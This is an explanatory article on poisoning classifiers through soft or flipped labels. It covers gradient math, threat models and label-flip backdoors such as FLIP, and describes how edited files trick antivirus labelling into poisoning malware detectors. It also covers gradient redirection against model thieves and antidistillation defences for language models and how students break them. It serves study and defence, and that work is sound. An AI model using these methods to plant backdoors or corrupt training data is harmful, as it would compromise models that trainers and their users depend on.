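# Attacks that steer training through soft labels, and how to defend against them

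## Soft labels, and who can change them before training

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as kinds of animal for photographs, or malicious and benign for files. Its makers collect example inputs, label them, and adjust the model's parameters until its outputs agree with the labels. The labels often come from someone else, such as paid annotators or the owner of another model. Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting training data to change the resulting model. A label attacker is a poisoner who alters only the labels. The trainer is the party that trains on the resulting data and wants a sound model.

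### From scores to a loss

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a photograph shows a cat, a dog or a deer. The network computes one raw score per class, the logit. Let the logits be (2, 1, 0), in that order. Softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

q_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

In this example, that gives q = (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). The function is differentiable, so a small change in a logit causes a small, computable change in every probability.

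A training target can be a hard label or a soft label. A hard label names exactly one class, so if the classes are cat, dog and deer, "cat" is (1, 0, 0). A soft label gives each class a probability, and the probabilities sum to one. If ten people look at a blurred photograph and six answer cat, three dog and one deer, their soft label is p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). A majority vote would reduce it to the hard label (1, 0, 0).

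Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, compares target and prediction:

H(p, q) = −Σ_c p_c log q_c

With the hard label, the loss is 0.41 and would reach zero only if the prediction were completely certain of that label. With the soft label, the loss is 0.91, just above its minimum of 0.90 at q = p. The same prediction is therefore much closer to the soft label than to the hard one.

Gradient descent moves each logit against the derivative of the loss, which is q − p. For the hard label, the gradient is (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090), so the step raises the cat score and lowers the other two. For the soft label, it is (0.065, −0.055, −0.010), which pushes the score slightly away from cat. Suppose someone changes the soft label to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The gradient becomes (0.265, −0.055, −0.210), and the upward push on the deer score is about 21 times as large as before. Cat still has the largest probability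 in the altered label, so a reviewer who checks only the leading class will find nothing wrong. The usual measure of such a change is the L1 distance, the sum of absolute differences between two labels, which is 0.4 here. The distance between soft labels ranges from 0 to 2, and changing one hard label to another gives the maximum of 2.

One reason to use soft labels is that disagreement among annotators can be informative. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on frozen features from pretrained models, once on the full distribution of votes and once on the majority vote. Across three datasets, soft labels cut the divergence between the model's predictions and the annotators' votes by 32% on average. Accuracy rose from 51.75% to 55.30% on one dataset and did not differ significantly on the other two.

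A trainer can also convert soft labels back into hard ones by drawing a class at random from the distribution at each step. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) explains that this optimises the same objective in expectation and adds variance that grows with annotator disagreement. Random drawing is therefore no defence, because tampered probabilities still influence training, though with more noise.

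The other major source of soft labels is distillation. One model, the teacher, produces class probabilities, and a second, usually smaller model, the student, trains on them. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the technique under that name. A confident teacher puts almost all its probability on one class, and the remainder barely affects the loss. Hinton and his colleagues therefore divide the logits by a temperature T before the softmax, which gives the less likely classes more weight. At T = 4, the logits (2, 1, 0) yield (0.419, 0.326, 0.254). On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when trained on hard labels alone and 74 when also trained to match the soft labels of a larger network. The larger network made 67.

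In one of their 2015 experiments, they removed every image of a 3 from the student's training data, and the student still classified 877 of the 1,010 test 3s correctly (86.8%). Correcting a single bias term, with the correction chosen on the test set, raised this to 98.6%. The student had learned about 3s only from the small probability of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits. Small probabilities spread over ordinary images can therefore teach a student to recognize a class that none of those images belongs to. This was useful for compressing models, but a dishonest teacher could use the same method to influence what a student learns.

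### Poisoning and backdoors

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts poisoning attacks by what they damage. Availability attacks degrade the model for everyone, while integrity attacks change particular outputs to serve the attacker's objective. Targeted poisoning changes the outputs for a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a photograph.

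A backdoored model's clean accuracy is its accuracy on untouched test inputs. Its attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger that it assigns to the attacker's chosen class. An attacker wants both to be high, because a model that fails ordinary tests won't be deployed. Even without an attack, the success rate is above zero. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) trained a network on entirely clean labels from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The network classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer and 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, so a defence that lowers the dog-to-cat success rate to 6% has removed the whole attack.

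NIST's list of attacker capabilities includes a "label limit", for poisoners who can insert or modify samples but cannot choose the labels. A label attacker can change only the labels. In NIST's definition of backdoor poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to both training samples and test inputs. Most earlier attacks worked that way, but *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) introduces FLIP, which plants a backdoor by flipping labels on clean images. No training image contains the trigger, though the attacker still has to present it once the model is in use.

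### Writing down the threat model

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, a claim of safety has no definite meaning. For instance, a certificate is a proof that a prediction cannot change if the attacker alters at most a stated number of labels, and it guarantees nothing if the attacker alters one more. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, describes attackers by goal, knowledge and capability. For label attacks, it helps to divide capability further, because the details determine which defences apply.

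**Who supplies the labels.** Crowd workers are the most familiar suppliers. Jha and colleagues point to ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images that people labelled by hand through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where anyone in an anonymous pool of workers can take the job. In distillation, whoever built the teacher model supplies the labels. In federated learning, many clients train jointly through a central server, and in some schemes each client sends soft labels. Language model developers collect annotators' judgements of which of two answers is better, and an annotator can flip these preferences as easily as any other label. Automatic tools also supply labels, as antivirus engines do for malware.

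The label budget limits how many labels an attacker can change, how far each one can move, or both. A hard-label attacker can only swap one class for another, while an attacker who writes soft labels can choose any probabilities that sum to one and can spread a small distortion over the whole dataset.

Whether soft labels are riskier than hard labels depends on how many people label each item. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) uses HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts that three crowd workers each marked as hateful, normal or offensive. Two votes for hateful and one for offensive give the soft label (0.67, 0, 0.33). Suppose one of the three workers is dishonest. On a post that all three would honestly have called hateful, that worker can move the soft label by an L1 distance of 0.67 but cannot change the majority vote. If the other two disagree, the dishonest worker decides the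 majority and can move the hard label by 2, the maximum L1 distance. In general, one vote among m moves a soft label by at most 2/m. For ChaosNLI, one of the datasets that Singh and colleagues used, each item has 100 annotators, so the limit is 0.02. With a single teacher, m is 1 and the bound is 2, so it does not restrict how far the teacher can move the label.

An attacker may know the training data, the architecture, and the optimiser and its settings. NIST calls an attacker with full knowledge white-box, one with little or none black-box, and everything in between grey-box. A trainer should usually assume the attacker knows the inputs, because an annotator has to see a picture to label it. Keeping the architecture secret seems to offer weak protection, since Jha and colleagues found that the FLIP attack still works when the attacker lacks full knowledge of the victim's architecture, data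 and hyperparameters.

Crowd workers normally submit their labels once, before training. A stronger attacker watches training and adapts the attack as it proceeds. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the model's parameters at every iteration and can revise the poisoning objective as those parameters change. Few crowd workers could do this, but the operator of a teacher model that labels each batch on request might be able to.

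An attacker may want to make the model worse overall or to cause one wrong prediction, as when a loan applicant wants the bank's model to approve their application. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies the second goal for an attacker who changes only labels and knows only that the victim uses a linear classifier. It looks for the smallest number of label changes that would allow some linear classifier to fit the altered data and give the attacker's answer on the chosen input. Deciding whether that number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so the paper computes upper and lower bounds. For one handwritten 0, changing two of about 1,400 labels was enough to make "4" a possible answer.

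Changing a small number of labels can make a misclassification possible, but the training algorithm may still settle on a model that doesn't make it. On the same digits, Gupta and colleagues relabelled the points behind their upper bound, about 11 per test image on average, and retrained. This produced the misclassification they wanted only 17% of the time. On a set of tweets, the attack nearly always worked, but it needed around 4,000 of 18,000 labels.

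A more ambitious attack than changing single predictions or planting a backdoor is to choose a whole target policy, meaning how the model should behave on every input, and pick labels that train the model to follow it. Honest distillation does the same with the teacher's behaviour as the target. Jha and colleagues note that if their labels exactly reproduced every training step of the attacker's own model, the victim would become a copy of that model. In practice the match is imperfect and the two models diverge.

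### Two pipelines compared

Here are the choices for a crowd-labelled image set and for a model distilled from someone else's teacher.

| Choice | Crowd-labelled images | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Label supplier | Colluding annotators | Owner of the teacher |
| Form of label | Hard, after a vote | Soft |
| Labels within reach | A small share | All of them |
| Movement per label | To any other class, L1 distance 2 | To any probabilities |
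| Knowledge of the inputs | Good, since annotators see them | Poor if the trainer runs the teacher privately |
| Timing | Fixed before training | Fixed for a downloaded teacher, adjustable for a hosted one |
| Likely goal | Backdoor or targeted error | Backdoor or whole policy |

Dey and Islam give an unusually complete version of the left-hand column. Their attacker flips 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, or 3%, knows the trigger, and has the compute to train models on the same images. Their defender has only the images and the labels as delivered, with no trusted subset and no knowledge of which classes are involved or whether an attack took place. The defender acts once, before training, by deleting suspicious examples. This is a form of label audit, which scores labels for suspicion and removes or corrects the worst. The 3% is an assumption about how many labels the attacker can change,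 and a few colluding accounts could change far more on a platform where they do most of the labeling.

In the right-hand column, a limit on the number of altered labels barely constrains the attacker, who writes all of them. The attacker is constrained by the need for the teacher to look competent and by the form in which the trainer receives it. A downloaded teacher is a fixed function that has to produce every label, but an attacker who sends a file of labels or answers queries over a network can choose each label separately. Jha and colleagues built softFLIP, a soft-label variant of their attack, for this pipeline.

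### When the attacker changes the file and a tool changes the label

When software assigns the labels, an attacker can change a label by altering the input. Developers of learned malware detectors often take their labels from antivirus engines or from VirusTotal, which runs each submitted file through about 70 engines. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (September 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues studied an attacker with no write access to labels and no knowledge of the detector. This attacker can only submit files and read the verdicts, as any member of the public can.

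Antivirus engines still rely heavily on matching short byte patterns, whereas a learned detector combines features of the whole file. A tiny edit can therefore reverse the engine's label while leaving the detector's features almost unchanged. Yang and colleagues found the decisive bytes by binary search, using about 19 queries per byte. Overwriting those bytes in malware changed the label to benign in 91% of attempts, averaged over 13 engines. Adding malware-like byte sequences to harmless programs changed the label to malicious in 86% of attempts, for the ten engines where they found a usable sequence. They then made many slightly different variants of each altered file and added them to the training data. The detector trained on these mislabeled near-copies of the target and afterwards misclassified the original file.

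They attacked 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs at once and averaged the results over eight detectors. The labels came either from Microsoft Defender alone or from 13 engines combined.

| Poisoned files per target | Training-set share per target | Share for all 60 targets | Success, Defender labels | Success, 13-engine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.22% | 64.6% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.40% | 79.8% | 70.4% |
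| 25 | 0.015% | 0.96% | 90.6% | 82.1% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.87% | 94.8% | 83.3% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.71% | 97.9% | 92.1% |

The study's headline result is 92% success with a budget of 0.06%, but that budget is per target. In the experiment that produced the 92%, poisoned files made up 3.7% of the training set. In two runs with a single target each, 0.06% was enough to make all eight detectors misclassify the target, which was the WannaCry ransomware in one run and a component of Kaspersky's antivirus in the other. Ordinary performance barely changed, with the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, staying within 0.15 points of the 97.43% measured without poisoning. In the 13-engine setting, the attack still succeeded 82% to 87% of the time against six existing defences.

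The evidence from the live service, VirusTotal, is more mixed. Altered harmless programs went from no detections to 25.9 on average, well past the threshold of about ten at which dataset builders commonly label a file malicious. Altered malware fell from 52.4 detections to 29.4, which still counts as malicious. Yang and colleagues therefore showed that an attacker can make harmless software look malicious on the real service, but they made malware look harmless only in their own 13-engine setup. They also added the poisoned files to the training sets directly, so it is unknown how many would survive a real builder's collection and filtering.

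An attacker who edits labels directly can change the label of any example already in the collection, whereas Yang's attacker has to add new files and wait for the tool to mislabel them, and gets only a verdict of malicious or benign, never a chosen probability. Locking down the label database would stop direct relabelling but not Yang's attack. Submitted files do leave traces, though, and Yang and colleagues recommend recording where each file came from, limiting the number or weight of near-duplicates, and running extra checks where engines give different verdicts. Near-duplicate checks don't help against someone who only edits labels, because that attack leaves the inputs unchanged.

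### From flipped labels to optimised ones

NIST dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generates signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. Work on attacking labels alone began with support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin. In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov showed that an adversary who controls some of the training data could subvert these classifiers. They tried flipping both random and adversarially chosen labels, according to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020).

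A year later, in 2012, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert gave the problem its current form in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*. The attacker picks flips within a budget to maximise the error of a classifier that the trainer will then fit to the flipped labels, so one optimisation problem is nested inside another. They abandoned an exhaustive search after a month, since choosing 20 flips among 300 labels allows more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations. Instead they simplified the attacker's objective and let each yes-or-no flip take any value between 0 and 1. They solved this continuous problem by alternating two standard optimisations, then rounded the results back to whole flips. The whole procedure took about three seconds. On many of ten real datasets, flipping 20 of 200 labels this way raised the error of one common type of support vector machine to 50%, no better than chance. The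 same number of random flips often had little effect, so tests with random label noise can badly understate the danger.

Later work attacked more kinds of model. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022), the open copy of a 2015 journal article by members of both groups, compared seven attack strategies on linear and non-linear machines. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* credits Zhao and colleagues with a 2017 gradient method that worked against several kinds of linear model without knowledge of the victim model. Deep networks were harder to attack because solving the inner problem takes an entire training run. In 2023, Jha and colleagues avoided this by treating the labels as continuous variables and improving them by gradient descent, so that each training step on clean images would imitate a step of a backdoored model. Their attack, FLIP, then rounds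 the result to hard labels, much as Xiao and colleagues did, though the softFLIP variant can leave the labels soft.

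## How far a change of label can move a model

A label affects training only through the gradient of the loss. For cross-entropy, that gradient is linear in the label, so anyone who knows the model can calculate exactly what one altered label does to one training step. The effect over a whole training run is much harder to predict.

### The gradient at the logits

The earlier example relied on the fact that the gradient at the logits is the prediction minus the label. To derive it, write y for the soft label and p for the prediction, as the literature on model stealing does (they were p and q before). The cross-entropy loss is

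L = −Σ_i y_i log p_i

Because p comes from a softmax, log p_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j). The derivative of log p_i with respect to the logit z_k is therefore −p_k, plus 1 when i and k are the same class. Multiplying these derivatives by −y_i and adding them up gives

∂L/∂z_k = p_k Σ_i y_i − y_k

A proper label sums to one, which leaves p_k − y_k, or p − y for all classes together.

Suppose the prediction is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the honest label is (1, 0, 0). The gradient is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). If an attacker changes the label to (0.8, 0.2, 0), the gradient becomes (−0.1, 0, 0.1). The upward push on the first class is a third as strong, and the downward push on the second disappears. The gradient has shifted by (0.2, −0.2, 0), which is the change in the label with its sign reversed. The prediction cancels out of this difference, so the same change of label causes the same shift whatever the prediction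 is.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, which determine its logits for a given input. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters, with one row per class. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is Jᵀ(p − y), so changing the label by δ shifts this gradient by −Jᵀδ. J is fixed for a given input and model state, so doubling the change in the label doubles the shift, and the effects of two changes add.

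If the L1 distance between two proper labels is e, switching between them shifts the logit gradient by a Euclidean length of at most e/√2. Both labels sum to one, so the increases and the decreases each total e/2, and the squares of each sum to at most (e/2)². In the example e is 0.4, so the limit is 0.283, and the shift reaches it because all the probability moved from one class to one other. Spreading the same movement over more classes would produce a shorter shift. Since e cannot exceed 2, no proper label can shift the logit gradient by more than √2. In parameter space the corresponding limit is e/2 times the largest distance between any two rows of J, which depends on the network and the input.

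These limits fail if the trainer's code accepts improper labels. Changing (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0.4) is also an L1 change of 0.4, but the new label sums to 1.4 and the gradient shifts by (0.28, 0.08, −0.36), which has length 0.463. Multiplying a label by ten multiplies the example's gradient by ten, as if the trainer had raised the learning rate for that example alone. A label with negative entries can do unlimited damage even if it sums to one, because the L1 distance is no longer capped at 2. The label (−9, 10, 0) gives the gradient (9.7, −9.8, 0.1), and its loss has no minimum because it keeps falling without bound as the first probability approaches zero. Rejecting every label with a negative entry or a sum other than one takes almost no computation and restores the limits.

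### From one step to a whole run

A label over ten classes has nine free dimensions, because the tenth probability follows from the others. Changing one example's label can therefore shift the gradient in at most nine independent directions, in a network that may have 100 million parameters. Changing every label in a batch of 128 examples allows at most 1,152. An attacker who controls 3% of the labels has about four of them in such a batch, which allows at most 36 directions, and averaging over the batch divides each example's contribution by 128. The directions depend on the inputs and the current parameters, which a label attacker doesn't choose. The starting label restricts them further. If it is (1, 0, 0), for example, probability can only move out of the first class. An attacker who knows the model's prediction for an example can also make that example's gradient zero by using the prediction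 as its label.

Even within these restrictions, changing labels can move a model considerably. In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 one image at a time, choosing each label to turn the update as far as possible from the direction the unaltered label would give. They used the exact parameters of the model in training, which few real attackers would have. The average turn was 4.4 degrees with an L1 limit of 0.1, 24.9 degrees near a limit of 1, and 114.7 degrees at the maximum of 2, where updates on average pointed partly backwards.

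If every step is turned by 25 degrees, each still has 91% of its length along the honest direction. In the same experiment, the model's test loss kept falling with a limit of 1, though more slowly, and rose with a limit of 2.

The effect of a label change on a single training step is a poor guide to its effect at the end of training, partly because other examples can counteract it. Suppose a model cannot tell ten images apart, nine of them carry the label (1, 0, 0), and an attacker has changed the tenth to (0, 0, 1). That change shifts the tenth image's gradient by √2, the largest shift possible with a proper label. After training, the model's prediction for all ten images still settles at the average label, (0.9, 0, 0.1), so the top class does not change. A network that can tell the images apart might instead memorise the changed label and keep its other predictions the same. Small shifts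 can also add up to a large effect if thousands of them point the same way, whereas large shifts in conflicting directions cancel.

Each step changes both p and J, so the best label at one step may be useless a hundred steps later. The FLIP attack of Jha and colleagues therefore imitates a whole sequence of steps, which is known as trajectory matching.

### API owners as label attackers

Much of what researchers know about steering a model through soft labels comes from work on preventing model theft. A company may sell access to a classifier through an API, a service that accepts inputs and returns class probabilities. A customer can send many images, collect the probabilities and train a copy on them, which is distillation without permission. The API's owner can respond by altering the probabilities. Here the owner is the label attacker and the thief is the trainer. Honest customers limit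 the owner's label budget because they need answers close to the true ones.

Orekondy and colleagues' defence, MAD (maximizing angular deviation), uses the turning of gradients described above. Searching for a label in small steps tends to get stuck at poor solutions, so MAD tries each hard label, picks the one that turns the gradient furthest, and mixes it into the honest label until the budget runs out. The owner doesn't know the thief's parameters, so it calculates the gradients on a surrogate network. On MNIST, MAD cut the accuracy of a thief with 50,000 queries from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the owner's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Picking the hard label at random worked poorly, so MAD's effect depends on the gradient information.

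MAD has two drawbacks. It needs a separate backward pass through the surrogate for every class, and it can only push the thief away from the honest direction, with no say over where the thief goes instead. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, removed both with a method they call gradient redirection. The owner chooses a target direction z in parameter space and looks for the altered label ỹ that moves the thief's update furthest along it:

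maximise ⟨Gᵀỹ, z⟩ subject to Σ_i ỹ_i = 1, ỹ_i ≥ 0 and ‖ỹ − y‖₁ ≤ e

Here G is the matrix of derivatives of the log-probabilities with respect to the parameters, again with one row per class, and Gᵀỹ is the thief's update before scaling by the learning rate. The objective equals Σ_i c_i ỹ_i, where c = Gz and c_i is the movement along z that one unit of probability on class i would produce. The objective and constraints are linear in ỹ, so the problem is a linear program. A general solver could handle it, but Mazeika and colleagues estimate that with tens of thousands of classes, storing the constraints for a single query could take more than 10 gigabytes.

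They use a greedy algorithm instead. It adds e/2 to the probability of the class with the highest value, or less if that probability reaches 1 first. It takes the same amount from the class with the lowest value, and when that class's probability reaches 0, it continues with the next lowest.

With the label (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), class values (−1, 0.5, 2) and a budget of 0.4, the algorithm moves 0.2 from the first class, which is worth least, to the third, which is worth most. The result is (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The movement along z changes from −0.7 + 0.1 + 0.2 = −0.4 to −0.5 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.2, so an update that led away from the target now leads towards it, although the top class is the same. The third class would become the top class only with a budget above 0.6. With a budget of 1.6, the algorithm would reduce the first class to 0, take another 0.1 from the second, and return (0, 0.1, 0.9).

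The greedy answer is optimal because any other answer either ties with it or can be improved by changing where probability is added or removed. If a solution adds probability to a class other than the most valuable one, adding it to the most valuable class instead raises the total and uses no more budget. If it takes probability from one class while a less valuable class still has some, taking it from the less valuable class instead also raises the total. Mazeika and colleagues turn this reasoning into a proof by induction. The algorithm's running time is that of sorting the classes by value.

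The remaining step is to compute the values c. Computing G directly takes one backward pass per class, but the algorithm needs only the product Gz, which double backpropagation can compute. An ordinary backward pass gives the update Gᵀỹ. Its inner product with z is a single number that depends on ỹ, and differentiating that number with respect to ỹ gives Gz for all classes at once. This adds about as much computation as three forward passes, regardless of the number of classes. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the whole procedure took 0.42 seconds per query, compared with 2.66 seconds for MAD.

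### How well redirection works

The full defence, GRAD², uses a vector of ones as the target, so that every altered label pushes every parameter of the thief's model upwards. This direction has no meaning for the task, but it is the same for every image, so the pushes accumulate. Mazeika and colleagues also tried pointing each update away from the gradient that the unaltered label would have produced, which is closer to what MAD does. That version was substantially weaker, which they attribute to pushes from different images cancelling out.

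In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the thief had about 184,000 images of the relevant classes. The stolen model had an error of 9% when trained on unaltered probabilities. With a one-percentage-point increase in the owner's own error, GRAD² raised the stolen model's error to 16.4%, and MAD raised it to 12.6%. On the bird images, a rival method that sends misleading answers to unusual queries did better than GRAD² when the owner could accept an increase of two or five points.

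The results look different when the budget is the average L1 distance between honest and altered labels.

| Average L1 distance | Thief's CIFAR-10 error with GRAD² |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.2 | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.5% |

Even though the owner in this experiment wrote every label that the thief trained on, moving the labels by an average of 0.2 lowered the thief's accuracy by only about one point. This is encouraging about general damage for a trainer who can enforce a tight limit on label movement. It is little evidence about backdoors or single targeted errors, which can succeed without lowering accuracy.

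All of this works only if labels designed for a surrogate also work on the thief's real model. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by checking whether the altered labels brought the real model's updates closer to the target. The labels did so when the surrogate had trained on the thief's own queries. Labels designed on randomly initialised surrogates, which MAD uses, transferred very poorly, and those designed on surrogates trained on the owner's data fell in between. Stopping the surrogate's training after 10 of 50 epochs gave the strongest defence in most cases. Such a surrogate resembles a model early in training, which suggests that influence at that stage matters more. The defence was almost as strong when the thief used a different architecture. However, the owner had all the queries before answering any, which is possible when labelling a complete file but not when an API answers one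 query at a time.

A thief can discard the altered probabilities and train on the top class alone. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) showed that this is enough to copy a model.

In the experiment closest to a malicious label attack, the owner tried to watermark the stolen model by making it assign a chosen class to one image from the test set. The thief never queried that image, so the owner used the labels on other images to imitate training on it. At each step, the target z was the update that training on the watermark image with the chosen class would have produced. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the stolen models gave the chosen class an abnormally high probability on the watermark image.

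An attacker could use the same procedure to cause a targeted error. But the owner in this experiment could see the thief's parameters and recalculated the target after every step, and someone who only hands over a file of labels can do neither. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that good surrogates would make watermarks possible without such access, but they did not test this in their reported experiment.

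### Antidistillation in language models

Since 2025, most work on this problem has moved to language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a student model usually trains on the resulting text. Each token then acts as a hard label from a vocabulary of many thousands of classes. The provider's most valuable output is often the reasoning trace, the intermediate working that leads to an answer.

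Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, apply almost the same calculation as gradient redirection. The provider keeps a small proxy model with parameters θ and a loss ℓ that measures performance on the task it wants to protect. If a student takes a small training step on token t, its loss on the task changes in proportion to

⟨∇ℓ(θ), ∇ log p(t; θ)⟩

This is the class value from before, with the gradient of the task loss as the target direction. The authors avoid double backpropagation by moving a copy of the proxy a tiny distance h along ∇ℓ and comparing the two models' log-probabilities:

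Δ(t) = [log p(t; θ + h∇ℓ) − log p(t; θ)] / h

Two forward passes give the value Δ(t) of every token t in the vocabulary. The provider then samples the next token with probability proportional to exp(log p_T(t)/τ + λΔ(t)), where p_T is the teacher's own distribution, τ the temperature and λ the strength of the defence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the teacher could keep 70% accuracy while its traces left a student worse than it had been before distillation. Raising the temperature enough to have the same effect on the student reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20%.

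The exponential form differs from the greedy rule because the budget is different. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Distillation Game* that the exponential form is the best response when the budget is KL divergence, which measures the change in probabilities by their ratios. Applied to the earlier label (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and values (−1, 0.5, 2), an exponential change with λ = 0.4 gives about (0.50, 0.26, 0.24). The L1 distance is again 0.4, but the movement along the target is 0.10, compared with 0.20 under the greedy rule. An exponential change moves every class that has nonzero probability a little and leaves the rest at zero. A KL limit measured from a hard label would therefore permit no change, whereas an L1 limit would permit some.

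In later tests, a student recovered most of the accuracy that antidistillation sampling had removed. Allouah and colleagues let the student estimate how useful each trace is, using much the same inner product as the provider, and give the useful ones more weight in training. On GSM8K, the defence cut an ordinary student's accuracy to 34%, but the reweighting student reached 52%, about five points below a student trained on unprotected traces. They also propose a defence that needs less computation and blends the teacher's token probabilities with those of a weaker model. This defence held the reweighting student to 49%.

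Even simpler countermeasures work. The altered traces often contain long repetitions. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), deleting the repetitions was enough to raise the student above its undistilled accuracy at every defense strength that kept the teacher's accuracy at 70% or better. Querying the teacher again when its answer was wrong, using twice as many queries as prompts, almost completely undid the defense at the three weakest settings tested.

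In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained students further after distillation, rewarding them for correct answers. Students harmed by low or mild settings of the defence ended up performing almost as well as students distilled from clean traces. The harm lasted only at a setting where the teacher lost 86% of its own performance and its traces were simply bad. Further training can therefore remove a large effect measured straight after distillation, at least when the attacker aimed to lower accuracy and the further training directly rewards accuracy. None of these experiments tested whether a backdoor would fade in the same way.

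Other recent defences edit the text of the traces. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports student accuracy of about 10% on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, which is close to guessing. A variant that replaced only 30 tokens per trace had little effect. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) concentrates its changes on a few influential parts of each trace to make them harder to detect. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) alters the style of the reasoning, and the damage survived automatic paraphrasing. A thief knows that the provider is hostile and so has good reason to clean the data. A trainer who trusts a supplier may not clean it, so changes that fail against a thief could still harm that trainer's model.

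### The attacker's own softmax

Gradient redirection finds the best label for one training step. An attacker who wants to optimise labels over many steps usually adjusts them by gradient descent and must keep them valid throughout. A common solution is to give every label its own adjustable scores w and set y = softmax(w). The scores can then take any values, and the labels are always positive and sum to one. The attacker's softmax is separate from the one inside the classifier.

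It also changes the gradient. Let g_k be the attacker's gain from a small increase in y_k. The chain rule, which *Concave Statistical Utility Maximization Bandits via Influence-Function Gradients* (2026) sets out for any smooth objective over probabilities, gives the gradient with respect to the scores as

∂/∂w_k = y_k (g_k − Σ_j y_j g_j)

The gradient for each class is the class's current probability times the difference between its gain and the average gain under the current label. With the label (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and gains (−1, 0.5, 2), the average is −0.4 and the gradient is (−0.42, 0.18, 0.24). If the label is (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), the average is almost exactly −1 and the gradient is (−0.0045, 0.0015, 0.0030). The third class still offers the attacker a gain of 2, but its gradient is 80 times smaller. The rare classes have small gradients because their probabilities are tiny, while the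 dominant class has a small gradient because it almost entirely determines the average, so its gain is close to that average. *Improving fine-grained understanding in image-text pre-training* (2024) describes the same effect in a different use of softmax, where the gradients of all entries vanish at the same rate as one entry approaches 1.

The classifier's softmax doesn't have this problem when combined with cross-entropy. If the model predicts (0.998, 0.001, 0.001) and the label is the third class, the gradient is (0.998, 0.001, −0.999), close to the largest possible. The derivative of the logarithm in the loss divides by the small probability, which cancels the factor that would otherwise shrink the gradient. The attacker's objective normally doesn't include this logarithm.

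Honest hard labels are the natural starting point for an attack, but the worst one for this method. An exact hard label would require infinite differences between scores. Labels can also get stuck on the way. With the same gains and the label (0.04, 0.95, 0.01), the gradient is (−0.058, 0.043, 0.015), so the second class's score rises faster than the third's, even though the third class has four times the gain. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) analyses this trap in reinforcement learning, where a dominant but inferior option reinforces itself while the best option is held back by its own low probability.

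An attacker can reduce the problem by starting from a softened version of the honest label. At (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the pull towards the third class is 0.139, about 46 times as strong as at (0.998, 0.001, 0.001). The attacker can avoid the problem altogether by changing the probabilities directly, as the greedy algorithm does, because a class with zero probability can then receive e/2 in a single move.

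## Optimising label flips to plant a backdoor in an image classifier

In an ordinary backdoor attack, many training examples pair the trigger with the target label, and the model learns to connect them. An attacker who can change only labels cannot add such examples, and it seems that a model trained without the trigger would not respond to it. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (Rong, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a widely held belief that nobody can plant a backdoor without altering training images.

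Label flipping also has a reputation as a crude attack that ordinary tests expose. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) supports this for random flips, but its result has little bearing on an attacker who chooses flips with care. On two datasets, random flips visibly lowered test scores, while conventional backdoors did limited damage to them and worked almost every time.

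A network can react to a pattern that was absent from its training images. Any pattern added to an image changes the features the network computes, and those features also vary among ordinary images. If the attacker finds ordinary images whose features have suitable values and relabels those images, the network may learn to associate the features with the target class.

### Triggers that the images already contain

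The simplest approach is to pick a trigger that already occurs in the training set. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) did this in *Clean-Image Backdoor* for multi-label models, which list every kind of object in a picture. Their trigger is a combination of objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light. The attacker finds the training photos that contain all three and falsifies their labels. Deleting "traffic light" teaches the model to overlook traffic lights in such scenes, and adding "truck" teaches it to report trucks that aren't there.

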